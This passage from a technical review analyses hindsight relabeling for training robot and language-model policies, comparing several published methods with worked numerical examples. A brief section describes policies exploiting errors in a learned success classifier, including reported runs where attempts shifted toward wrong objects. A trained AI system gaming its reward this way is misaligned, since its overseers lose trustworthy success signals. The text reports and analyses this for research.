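and the formula above minimizes it. Training the policy reduces the same divergence by changing the attempts while the instructions stay fixed. In that case $\log Z(g)$ is a constant, so ordinary reinforcement learning can ignore it. Relabeling changes the instruction, so the term has to stay.

The formula simplifies when each instruction is either satisfied or not. If the reward is 0 for a success and $-\infty$ for a failure, then $e^{R_g(\tau)}$ is 1 or 0, and $Z(g)$ is proportional to the chance that random actions satisfy $g$. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate $Z(g)$ from a batch of stored experience, so here the estimate is the share of stored attempts that satisfy $g$. Each instruction that an attempt satisfies has a probability proportional to $p(g)/Z(g)$.

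The table applies this to the 100 attempts above, assuming that the four instructions are equally common and that no attempt moves more than one object. The last two columns show the average number of attempts that get each label when the algorithm chooses evenly among the true instructions and when it uses the formula.

| Instruction | Attempts that satisfy it | $1/Z(g)$ | Probability as the label for $\tau_1$ | Labels, even choice | Labels, formula |
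|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "put the tape in the bowl" | 5 | 20 | 58% | 1 | 3 |
| "put something in the bowl" | 10 | 10 | 29% | 4 | 6 |
| "move the tape" | 30 | 3.3 | 10% | 14 | 19 |
| "move something" | 90 | 1.1 | 3% | 71 | 62 |

For $\tau_1$, the formula strongly favors the most specific instruction. But it changes the overall mix of labels much less. "Move something" still gets 62 of the 90 labels because 55 attempts satisfy no other instruction on the list. A longer list of instructions would help, as would discarding those attempts.

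Hindsight experience replay with final states as goals is a special case in which only one goal fits each attempt, so the formula selects that goal whatever the value of $Z(g)$.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the importance of the partition function $Z(g)$ on a simulated running robot by adding a constant bonus to the reward for one task. When the relabeling omitted $Z(g)$, it assigned too many attempts to that task, and the policy trained on them did much worse. When the relabeling included $Z(g)$, the bonus made no difference, because adding $c$ to every total reward for a task also multiplies its $Z(g)$ by $e^c$, and the two changes cancel.

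On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, the method learned at least as fast as the alternatives, which included relabeling with the final state, relabeling with a random task, and not relabeling. It also worked for tasks that have no goal state, such as walking with a given balance of speed, height and effort. None of these experiments used language instructions.

Applying the formula to language raises two problems. The first is the scale of the reward. With the usual reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $e^{R_g(\tau)}$ is 2.7 or 1, so a failed instruction keeps a substantial weight. In the example above, "move something" would have a weight of 1.07 for $\tau_1$, and an instruction that $\tau_1$ fails and only 1% of attempts satisfy would have a weight of 0.98, so the two would be almost equally likely to become the label. The reward for success must therefore be much larger, or the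 algorithm must first remove every instruction that the attempt does not satisfy.

The other problem is that the judge of success can make mistakes. Suppose that only one attempt in a thousand satisfies an instruction, but the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the others. The judge then accepts about 2.1% of all attempts, and only about 5% of those are real successes. Because few attempts appear to satisfy the instruction, the formula gives it a large weight. Dividing by $Z(g)$ can therefore favor the labels most likely to be wrong.

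### Ranking an attempt against earlier ones

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the partition function by ranking. Their algorithm draws $K$ candidate tasks at random and compares the new attempt with $N$ recent ones on each task. It then picks the task on which the attempt ranks highest:

$$g' = \arg\max_{g} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{R_g(\tau) \ge R_g(\tau_j)\}.$$

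An easy task is unlikely to be chosen because most earlier attempts also did well on it. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter because each attempt is compared only with others on the same task.

If several tasks tie, the algorithm picks the one with the highest advantage, $R_g(\tau) - V(s_0, g)$, where $V(s_0, g)$ is the current policy's expected reward from the starting state on task $g$. A version that needs less computation skips the ranking and uses only the advantage.

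With yes-or-no instructions, the tie-break almost always decides which one is chosen, because a successful attempt does at least as well as every earlier attempt, so every instruction it satisfies gets the top rank of 100%. The advantage is then 1 minus the policy's expected success, which favors the instruction the policy is least likely to carry out when told to. This differs from $Z(g)$, which depends on how often attempts satisfy an instruction, whatever the agent was told to do. If the agent has mastered an instruction but rarely satisfies it by accident, Eysenbach and colleagues' formula would give it a high weight, but its advantage here would be low.

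A small change to the ranking, counting only the earlier attempts that the new one strictly beats, would bring the two methods closer together. A satisfied instruction would then score $1 - Z(g)$, with $Z(g)$ estimated from the $N$ attempts, so the algorithm would always choose the rarest true instruction. Eysenbach and colleagues' formula favors that instruction but sometimes chooses others. Always choosing the rarest would make the judge's errors even more damaging.

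Li and colleagues tested how well their methods recover the right task. They trained a policy to move a point to a target while avoiding an obstacle and limiting energy use, with a different balance of these aims in each task. They then ran the policy on 1,000 random tasks and used each method to infer the task from the attempt. Ranking gave estimates close to the true energy weight, with some noise. Using the advantage alone was slightly more precise, except on tasks that weighted energy heavily. Choosing the task with the highest reward worked poorly.

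In five simulated environments, both methods learned faster and ended with higher rewards than training without relabeling or with random tasks. The rewards were graded, so the experiments don't show how the methods would work when most candidates tie.

### Keeping every achieved goal

Another approach is to use every true instruction. *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents with a method called Hindsight Supervised Learning. A large model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads the record of each attempt and lists every goal the agent achieved, including intermediate goals in successful attempts. For each goal, the method keeps the attempt up to the point where the agent achieved it. A small model, Llama-3.2-1B, then learns to imitate these examples along with ordinary demonstrations.

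An agent that wasn't trying to achieve a goal probably took a roundabout route to it, so the method makes two corrections. The large model marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal, and the agent doesn't learn to imitate the irrelevant ones. The method also samples each example with weight

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{0.8} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant actions and $T$ is the total number. The ratio $n/T$ measures how direct the route was, and $n$ serves as a rough measure of difficulty. An example with 3 relevant actions out of 20 gets a weight of 0.66, and one with 9 out of 12 gets 7.1.

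The benefit was largest in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where one attempt can achieve several goals. In rooms that the agent had not seen in training, the success rate rose from 75.9% with demonstrations alone to 96.3%, averaged over three runs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where each attempt can achieve only one goal, the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100.

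Li, Wu and colleagues also tested the method in ALFWorld with parts of it removed. The table shows success rates in unseen rooms for agents trained with 800 demonstrations and with the full set of more than 3,200.

| Training | 800 demonstrations | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| Without the sampling weights | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Imitating irrelevant actions too | 58.2% | 90.3% |
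| Relabeling only failed attempts, with only the final goal achieved | 67.9% | 70.2% |

With few demonstrations, nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the agent also imitated irrelevant actions. With the full set, an agent trained by relabeling only the final goals of failures did worse than one trained on demonstrations alone. Li, Wu and colleagues point out that a stronger agent produces fewer failures to relabel. This explains why the agent with relabeled final goals stopped improving, but not why it did worse.

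Keeping every goal still leaves the instructions unbalanced, because easy goals turn up more often. In the experiment with 800 demonstrations, simple "put" tasks were the most common relabeled goal, and the agent succeeded at all of them. Tasks that required examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled examples, and the agent succeeded at about 55% of them. The sampling weights favor long, direct solutions but ignore how common a goal is. Weighting each example by $1/Z(g)$ instead would give every type of goal the same total weight, but it would repeat the few examples of rare goals many times.

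The large model also makes mistakes. Li, Wu and colleagues checked 200 relabeled examples and found 90% correct. In one error, the model labeled an attempt "put a cool tomato in fridge" when the agent had cooled a tomato with the fridge but never put it inside. The less specific description, that the agent cooled a tomato, would have been true, but it was not on the list of allowed goals, which the method uses to define what counts as an achievement.

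Matthews and colleagues go further and train on every goal in a fixed list, whether or not the agent achieved it. In their version of Craftax, the agent can satisfy several goals at the same moment, such as having a stone pickaxe, carrying five pieces of wood and standing next to a furnace. Their network estimates the value of each action for all 512 goals at once, so training is only 34% slower than it would be for one goal. Relabeling each attempt separately for every goal would be 264 times slower than their method.

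The network made progress on many hard goals but was often worse than standard methods on easy ones, probably because it had to divide its capacity among all 512 goals. Combining it with an ordinary network that receives the commanded goal as an input solved this problem. The method needs a finite list of goals and a reliable check for each one, so it can't handle open-ended instructions.

### Deleting the requirements that were not met

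Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, work with language models that write text under several constraints. An instruction might ask for a rhyming description of Paris that mentions the river and is under 100 words. If the answer rhymes and mentions the river but runs to 150 words, their method, Hindsight instruction Replay, deletes the word limit from the instruction and stores the answer as a success for the shortened version. It also stores the answer with the original instruction as a failure. Programs check constraints such as length, and a language model judges constraints such as style.

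This keeps the new instruction close to the commanded one, but an answer that met few constraints ends up with a nearly empty instruction. The method therefore selects which failures to use. For each prompt, the model writes six answers, and the method picks two failures with the highest value of

$$F(y) = F_{\text{div}}(y) + \lambda F_{\text{int}}(y),$$

where $F_{\text{int}}$ is the share of constraints that the answer met. $F_{\text{div}}$ measures how uncertain the model was while writing, added up over every token, so it also tends to favor long answers. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step, which gradually shifts the selection toward answers that nearly succeeded.

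Zhang and colleagues trained three models and tested them on seven benchmarks. Their method scored 3.2 percentage points higher on average than reinforcement learning that rewarded the share of constraints met. Choosing the failures at random still gave an average gain of 1.9 points, so most of the benefit came from rewriting the instructions and the rest from selecting which failures to use.

Deletion can't produce a label that describes something the agent did without being asked. For $\tau_2$, removing "in the bowl" leaves roughly "move the green container", which is a good label. For $\tau_1$, the unmet requirement is the object, and removing it leaves "put something in the bowl" rather than the more informative "put the tape in the bowl". Deletion also requires instructions that divide into parts a judge can check separately, and lists of writing constraints divide this way more easily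 than most robot commands.

### Asking for one concrete instruction

The simplest approach is to ask the captioner for a single instruction at a useful level of detail. For example, Xu and colleagues ask for fewer than 20 words and short object names. This approach requires no list of goals and no estimate of how common each instruction is.

When one true instruction implies another, keeping only the more specific one loses little information. An attempt that satisfies "put the tape in the bowl" must also satisfy "put something in the bowl", so a program or language model could add the generic instruction later without watching the video again. It couldn't infer the specific instruction from the generic one. But if the robot opens a drawer and then moves a cup, neither action implies the other, so a caption that mentions only the cup leaves out the opening of the drawer.

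The right level of detail also depends on the task. For navigation, Kim and colleagues caption the whole path, because a destination alone leaves out most of what the agent did. Short object names can also leave out needed detail. If there are two bowls on a table, "put the tape in the bowl" doesn't identify which one.

Using a single caption per attempt also does not balance the training data. If a robot grabs the tape in most attempts, most of the captions will be about tape. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive behavior leaves few useful instructions to find, and that overly generic captions add noise. They tested several parts of their prompt, but not how specific the instruction should be.

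## Training a policy on its relabeled failures

Once a failed attempt has a correct caption, the simplest way for the policy to learn from it is imitation. Xu and colleagues' method, Learning from Hindsight, uses reinforcement learning instead. The method appears in two versions of their paper, one titled *Learning More from Less*.

### Policies that ignore their instructions

The method trains vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. *Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu et al., 2026) describes two common designs. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into bins and predicts a bin, much as a language model predicts a word. The π models output continuous movements directly. Both first learn by imitating demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can then take them beyond the demonstrations.

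A VLA policy can do well on familiar tasks while paying little attention to its instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied policies that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a simulated robot benchmark whose test tasks are nearly identical to its training tasks. Success rates collapsed when the researchers moved the objects or changed the task. In one scene, the robot was told to put the salad dressing in a basket, but alphabet soup had replaced the dressing, and the robot grasped the soup. When the instruction was "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements as before.

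Such failures are well suited to relabeling because the robot's behavior is often coherent. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on LIBERO-PRO tasks that keep a familiar scene but change the object or the goal in the instruction.

### Why a group of failures gives no gradient

Xu and colleagues build on group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. GRPO samples several attempts at the same task and compares each one's reward with the group's average, whereas PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward.

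For a robot, a group consists of $K$ attempts at the same instruction $g$. Attempt $\tau_i$ receives the reward $R_i = S(\tau_i, g)$, which is 1 or 0, and its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

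If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The gradient is a sum weighted by the advantages, so it is also 0. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves this for any group with equal rewards, including one in which every attempt succeeds. Xu and colleagues discard these groups.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that a group is useless is

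$$p^K + (1-p)^K.$$

A group of attempts gives no gradient when all of them fail. With groups of eight, this happens 43% of the time if the policy succeeds on 10% of attempts, and 92% of the time if it succeeds on 1%. A policy that never succeeds gets no gradient, however many attempts it makes.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that language models performed worse at training checkpoints where they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (a correlation of −0.86). Some of that correlation is expected because weaker models fail more often, so it doesn't show how much harm is done by losing the gradients from those problems.

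*When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists several existing remedies, such as spending more attempts on some tasks than on others, or using known answers to correct failures. Deng and colleagues add a small score for movement quality, such as avoiding collisions, so that GRPO can rank attempts with the same outcome. On four simulated tasks, their method needed up to 56% fewer attempts to reach a given success rate. But a failed attempt with better movement isn't necessarily closer to success. Deng and colleagues also acknowledge that their argument for the method doesn't hold when no attempt at the task ever succeeds.

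Learning from Hindsight can start from zero successes because its captioner, unlike HIGhER's, is a pretrained VLM.

### Relabeling a whole group

In simulation, the method works on groups of eight attempts:

1. The robot makes eight attempts at the commanded instruction and receives the usual rewards. If the average reward is below 0.8, meaning that at most six attempts succeeded, the group qualifies for relabeling.
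2. The algorithm picks one of the failed attempts at random. A VLM watches the video and either writes a hindsight instruction $g'$ or answers that nothing meaningful happened, in which case the algorithm doesn't use the caption.
3. The same VLM checks all eight attempts against $g'$. It gives 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and 0.5 if it is unsure. The prompt tells it to compare the first and last frames and check each requirement separately.
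4. The algorithm computes new advantages from these scores and trains the policy on both the original group and the relabeled one.

If the hindsight instruction repeats the commanded one, apart from capitalization and punctuation, the original rewards stand.

All eight attempts need the same hindsight instruction because GRPO compares their scores. If one attempt scored 1 on "move the tape" and another scored 0 on "put the tape in the bowl", the difference might only mean that the second instruction was harder.

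The following example uses invented rewards. The commanded instruction is $g_1$, "put the green container in the bowl", and all eight attempts fail. The VLM captions attempt 1 as $g_2$, "put the tape in the bowl".

| Attempts | What the arm does | Reward for $g_1$ | Advantage for $g_1$ | Score for $g_2$ | Advantage for $g_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | puts the tape in the bowl | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1.60 |
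| 3 | releases the tape near the bowl, out of the camera's view | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.44 |
| 4 | pushes the container toward the bowl | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 5 and 6 | lifts the tape and drops it on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 7 and 8 | touches nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 |

The scores for $g_2$ have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.43. When the instruction is $g_2$, training now makes the actions in attempts 1 to 3 more likely and those in the other five less likely. Attempt 4 would count as a success for "move the green container", but the group has only one caption, so the algorithm doesn't use it.

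In the example, the relabeled group also never trains the policy on $g_1$, so nothing in the update directly discourages the robot from grabbing the tape when the instruction is about the container. Any improvement on $g_1$ has to come from generalization, for example if the policy learns what "tape" refers to or how to put things in a bowl.

A little generalization can be enough for ordinary GRPO to start learning. If it raises the success rate on $g_1$ from 0.1% to 5%, the share of groups with at least one success rises from under 1% to 34%.

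An attempt scored 0.5 for "unsure" can get the same advantage as a clear success, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards. A group with one "unsure" and seven failures produces the same advantages as a group with one clear success and seven failures, with about 2.65 for the best attempt. The "unsure" option therefore lowers a doubtful attempt's advantage only when other attempts in the group score 1.

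Xu and colleagues also tested which groups to relabel. A success-rate threshold of 0.8 worked better than 0.5 or 0.1, and better than relabeling every group or a random 70% of them. With eight attempts per group, a threshold of 0.1 selects only groups with no successes. Since the higher thresholds did better, some of the benefit comes from groups that already had a gradient.

*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) points out that in these mixed groups, GRPO gives every action in a failed attempt the same negative advantage, even if the robot made only one mistake. Relabeling can give the same actions credit under another instruction.

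The total training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GRPO}} + \lambda L_{\text{hindsight}}.$$

Xu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that the two parts are about the same size. They also cap the hindsight loss because noisy scores early in training occasionally made it very large.

### Correcting for the original instruction

GRPO, unlike the off-policy algorithms in hindsight experience replay, estimates how to improve the policy from attempts the policy has just made at the instruction it is training on. In a relabeled group, the policy acted in response to $g$ but trains on $g'$, for which it might have acted differently.

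Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, derived an exact correction. The probability of an attempt is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. The world responds in the same way whatever the instruction was, so those terms cancel when we compare the attempt's probability under the two instructions:

$$\frac{p(\tau \mid g')}{p(\tau \mid g)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)}.$$

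Here $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$ after observing $o_t$ under instruction $g$. Weighting each attempt by this ratio gives the correct gradient for $g'$ on average. An attempt counts for more when the policy is more likely to make it under $g'$ than under $g$.

The ratio is a problem because it is a product over the whole attempt. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, its median was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$. Small differences can produce a number this low. If every action is 90% as likely under the new instruction, the product falls to that level after 256 actions. A typical relabeled attempt therefore has almost no effect on training, while a rare attempt with a large weight can dominate the update.

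Rauber and colleagues found this correction unstable even in short tasks. They rescaled the weights across each batch of attempts, which introduces some bias but reduces noise. With this change, their method learned to match target strings of 16 bits, while an ordinary policy gradient did no better than chance. It also learned to push a block with a simulated robot arm that had eight possible actions, in attempts of at most 50 steps. Removing the weights made the method more sensitive to its settings.

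Xu and colleagues use a separate ratio for each step instead:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, g')}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t, g)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that made the attempt and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. This avoids the collapse, but the resulting gradient is biased. It accounts for how likely the action was in a given situation, but not for how likely the robot was to get into that situation. Suppose the robot knocks over the container on its way to the tape. A policy told to fetch the tape might have gone straight there, but the per-step ratio gives no less weight to what the robot does after the collision.

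GRPO also limits how far each update can change the policy. In ordinary training, $r_t$ starts at 1 because both policies are the same and have the same instruction, but relabeling changes the instruction, so $r_t$ can start far from 1. In a successful attempt, an action that is a tenth as likely under $g'$ as under the original instruction contributes only a tenth as much to the update as usual. With the 20% limit that Xu and colleagues used on the physical robot, an action that is already more than 1.2 times as likely under $g'$ contributes nothing. The update is therefore weak for successful actions that the policy would rarely choose under the new instruction, which are the ones it most needs to learn. This matters less for a policy that ignores its instructions, because $r_t$ stays close to 1.

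The case for the per-step ratio is empirical, because the ratio is not guaranteed to improve performance on the hindsight instruction, let alone on the commanded one.

### Results in simulation

Xu and colleagues first tried Learning from Hindsight on one LIBERO task, closing a microwave, which the initial policy never completed. Ordinary GRPO discarded almost every group, and its success rate stayed at zero. Learning from Hindsight kept nearly 80% of the groups and reached 60% success.

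Many of the captions described a mug that the robot kept grasping or bumping, and had little to do with closing a microwave. Xu and colleagues suggest that these captions helped the policy tell the commanded instruction apart from others. This is plausible, but the effect must be indirect, because the relabeled groups don't train the policy on the commanded instruction.

The main comparison used LIBERO-PRO tasks on which the initial policy, π0.5, had a success rate near zero. Xu and colleagues trained the policy with each method for 40 steps, using four random seeds and the same number of attempts per step. Learning from Hindsight matched GRPO's final performance after about 5 steps, while GRPO took nearly 30. Xu and colleagues describe this as a fivefold improvement in efficiency. At 64 attempts per step, Learning from Hindsight needed about 320 attempts and GRPO about 1,900.

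They measured performance as the gain over the initial policy,

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{current success rate}}{\text{initial success rate}} - 1.$$

This measure can make small improvements look large. Going from 1% to 10% counts as a gain of 9, while going from 10% to 40% counts as a gain of 3. An average over several sets of tasks therefore depends heavily on the sets with the lowest initial success rates. These rates are also hard to measure precisely, since 1% of the 480 attempts in each evaluation is only about five successes. The number of attempts needed to match GRPO is a better guide to the benefit than the gain.

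Learning from Hindsight also did better than GRPO with rewards from Robometer, a reward model by Liang and colleagues that estimated each attempt's progress on the commanded instruction. Xu and colleagues conclude that more detailed rewards are not enough when the robot rarely makes progress on its task.

This comparison is harder to interpret because GRPO kept only 20–40% of groups with either kind of reward, while Learning from Hindsight kept 70–80%. Progress estimates are graded, so the eight in a group should rarely be exactly equal, and most groups should have had a gradient. If the training code discarded groups before using the progress estimates, the comparison understates how much those estimates can help.

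The method also outperformed GRPO with two other VLA policies, GR00T and OpenVLA-OFT. In preliminary tests, it helped even when the instruction was familiar and only the objects' positions had changed. Misunderstanding the instruction can't fully explain the failures in that case, so the relabeled attempts may also teach the robot how to handle objects in unfamiliar places.

### Results on a physical robot

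For the experiment with the green container, Xu and colleagues first trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each of nine tasks. The robot learned to put the container, the tape and the bowl on racks, in drawers or in front of the camera, but none of the demonstrations showed it putting anything into the bowl. Captions such as "move the tape to the bowl" were useful, perhaps because they describe the part of the commanded task that the demonstrations lacked.

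A person judged whether each attempt carried out the commanded instruction. Training took five steps, each with 32 attempts in groups of four. After 128 attempts, the success rate with Learning from Hindsight was about twice that of GRPO. After 160, it was 56%, compared with 22% for GRPO.

These percentages match 18 and 7 successes in 32 evaluation attempts. A difference that large is unlikely to come from luck in the evaluation alone. But Xu and colleagues trained each method only once, so they can't tell how much the result would vary between training runs. GRPO couldn't start learning until an attempt succeeded by accident, so a single early success could have changed its result considerably. The experiment shows that the method can work on a real robot, but the simulated tests are better evidence of how much it helps.

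### Which parts of the method matter

Learning from Hindsight simultaneously adds new wording, scores from a VLM and many more groups with a gradient. Xu and colleagues ran controls to separate the effects of these changes.

| Control | What changed | Result | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing only | A paraphrase replaced the commanded instruction, with the original rewards | Slightly better than GRPO | Varied wording is enough |
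| Reward only | The VLM scored attempts on the commanded instruction | Slightly better than GRPO | The VLM's scores are enough |
| Random reward | Random numbers replaced the VLM's scores | Limited improvement | Any gradient is better than none |
| More updates | GRPO and PPO took more training steps on each batch of attempts | Worse than Learning from Hindsight | GRPO trains too little on its data |
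| Permuted captions | Captions went with the wrong attempts | 0% success, compared with 94% for correct captions | Captions help even if they don't match |

The first two controls show that neither change is enough on its own, but there was little reason to expect that either would be. Rephrasing the instruction for a group of eight failures leaves all eight rewards equal, so it can't produce a gradient there. If the VLM scores the same group on the commanded instruction, the correct score is 0 for every attempt, and only an error or an "unsure" can make the scores differ.

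The random rewards are a better test because they do give the discarded groups a gradient. They helped only a little, so the benefit doesn't come merely from keeping more groups.

The permuted captions provide the strongest evidence that a caption has to match what the robot did, but Xu and colleagues ran this test only on the microwave task. The 94% for correct captions also differs from the 60% in their other microwave experiment, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

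The result contrasts with Ding's experiment on web tasks, where random instructions still produced about 30% of the improvement that correct ones did. Ding's agents learned by imitation, and imitating recorded web actions may teach something useful, such as how to operate a website, even if the instruction is wrong. The microwave policy could already move the arm competently but lacked the right connection between words and movements, which permuted captions destroy.

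Xu and colleagues also adapted Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR), an older method developed for language models in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). In HIR, a model receives the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If its answer is wrong, a program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then learns to imitate both correct and wrong answers, each paired with the instruction it fits. An additional loss makes each answer less likely under instructions and questions that it doesn't belong to.

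In its original setting, HIR averaged about 68% accuracy across twelve reasoning tasks, compared with 56% for imitating only the correct answers and 35% for PPO. On a task that required tracking five people as they swapped objects, HIR reached 61.2%, while the other two methods stayed at the starting accuracy of 15.6%.

On robot tasks, the adapted version of HIR did much worse than ordinary reinforcement learning, with a success rate of 1.5% after 20 training steps on one set of LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 22.8% for GRPO. So relabeling failures doesn't automatically help, and how the policy learns from them matters. HIR differs from Learning from Hindsight in both its instructions and its training algorithm, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference was responsible. HIR's original instructions also contain much less information, since "wrong answer" doesn't describe what the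 model did.

Imitation can work with more descriptive captions. Kim and colleagues trained navigation agents to imitate their own routes, relabeled with hindsight instructions, while an expert corrected their actions on the original instructions. One agent's success rate in unfamiliar buildings rose from 57.2% to 62.6%. On a second dataset, with longer routes and more detailed instructions, the improvement was only about one percentage point. These agents could learn from the expert's corrections even when they failed, so they had less to gain from relabeling than a robot that depends on rare successes.

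Kim and colleagues also found that weighting each caption by how well it matched the video worked better than weighting them all equally. The success rate was 62.6% with individual weights, 59.1% with a fixed weight of 0.1 and 58.6% with a fixed weight of 1. But the individual weights averaged about 0.32 and varied little, and Kim and colleagues reported no results for a fixed weight near that average. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a better average weight rather than from identifying the bad captions.

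### When the failures are all alike

Even with a correct caption, relabeling gives a training signal only if the attempts in a group have different outcomes. If all eight attempts put the tape in the bowl, all eight score 1 on "put the tape in the bowl". Every advantage is then zero, just as it was when all eight failed at the original instruction.

Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the randomness of the robot's movements. The robot repeated itself when there was too little and behaved incoherently when there was too much. Both GRPO and Learning from Hindsight worked best at an intermediate level, but Learning from Hindsight benefited more from it.

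The method may also help keep behavior varied. Late in training on the microwave task, the GRPO policy kept approaching the same mug in much the same way, while the policy trained with relabeling interacted with objects in more varied ways. This is only suggestive, since it comes from a sample of videos.

Bad captions remain a problem despite the precautions in the prompt. In one example, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the VLM captioned the attempt "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl". A false caption like this can produce a positive example if the scoring step accepts it, and the same VLM does both the captioning and the scoring.

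Captioning and scoring also take considerable computing power. In simulation, they added about 155 seconds to each training step, using a separate machine with eight H100 GPUs. On the physical robot, 32 attempts of up to 30 seconds each can take 16 minutes, plus the time to reset the scene, so a similar delay would be minor compared with the time saved by needing fewer attempts. In simulation, where attempts are easy to run, the same computing power could instead be used to run more of them.

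## Successful attempts filed as negatives

Many reward models train alongside the policy and treat every attempt it makes as a negative example. As the policy improves, more of these labels are false negatives.

### Why every attempt becomes a negative

Adding every state the policy visits to the negatives, even successful ones, helps keep the policy from exploiting errors in the success classifier. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well, including unfamiliar situations that the classifier scores too highly. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) points out that a fixed set of negatives prevents this only if it covers every situation the robot could reach. VICE, the earlier method it builds on, instead adds the states the policy visits to the negatives and keeps retraining the classifier, so a state with a mistakenly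 high score soon becomes a negative and its score falls. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes VICE as a remedy for the same problem.

*CriticHack* reports five training runs against a fixed reward model, Robometer. Of the attempts that had originally failed in some way other than targeting the wrong object, 302 became successes, but 189 became attempts on the wrong object.

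Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a similar scheme. A discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the agent's attempts, and the agent earns more reward the more its attempts resemble the demonstrations. *TAD* (2026) still trains vision-language-action policies this way, with recordings of a teacher policy as the demonstrations. It describes the reward as a measure of resemblance to the teacher, not of success. The difference matters once the agent starts to succeed, because the discriminator is still trained to treat its successes as negatives.

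### How far the score of a success falls

The score that minimizes the cross-entropy loss is $D = p/(p+n)$, where $p$ and $n$ are how often a pair appears among the positives and the negatives. Suppose that the positives for an instruction are all expert demonstrations, the negatives are all the agent's attempts at it, and both classes have equal weight. A share $s$ of the agent's attempts succeed, and these look just like the expert's. A successful attempt that appears with frequency $p$ among the positives then appears with frequency $sp$ among the negatives, so its score is

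$$D = \frac{p}{p + sp} = \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

Failures never appear among the positives, so their ideal score is 0. The table also shows what happens to two common rewards based on the score. GAIL-style methods often use the first, and *TAD* uses the second.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Score of a success | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D - \log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | unbounded | unbounded |
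| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.40 | 2.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

With an ideal classifier, every success passes Bahdanau and colleagues' reward threshold of 0.5 until the agent is perfect. The score is then exactly 0.5, and the reward disappears. Until then, a success still scores higher than a failure, so the formula alone doesn't explain why training would break down. But the margin above 0.5 shrinks as the agent improves, and small departures from the assumptions can eliminate it.

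Class balance also affects the score that successes receive. With $\lambda$ negatives for every positive and a success rate of $s$, the score becomes $1/(1+\lambda s)$. At three negatives to one positive, successes fall to 0.5 when only a third of attempts succeed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) found the same effect without a discriminator in *SQIL*, which gives a constant reward of 1 to demonstrations and 0 to everything the agent does. The average reward for expert-like behavior therefore falls as the agent learns. Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations keeps this average from falling to zero. They also recommend stopping once the training loss reaches its minimum.

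The agent's successes may also differ from the expert's in ways that don't matter. Suppose the expert puts the tape on the left and right sides of the bowl equally often. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, but 90% of its successes are on the left. A success on the left scores $0.5/(0.5+0.72) = 0.41$, while one on the right scores 0.86. Under the 0.5 rule, most of the agent's successes would earn nothing. Training would push the agent toward the right side, and successes on the left could then score higher than those on the right.

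With few demonstrations, the discriminator can memorize them and score them near 1, while scoring the agent's equally good attempts near 0. The value $1/(1+s)$ is therefore an optimistic estimate of the score a real discriminator gives a successful attempt.

### Discarding the attempts that score highest

Bahdanau and colleagues noticed that their own method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), can file successful attempts as negatives. Its positive examples are a fixed set of instructions paired with images of the finished task. Its negatives come from a buffer of 100,000 recent images from the agent's episodes, each paired with the instruction the agent was given.

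AGILE uses the usual cross-entropy loss but filters the negatives first. It ranks a sample from the buffer by the reward model's current score, keeps the lowest-scoring share, $\rho$, as negatives, and discards the rest as possible successes. At $\rho = 25\%$, it has to draw 512 pairs to get 128 negatives.

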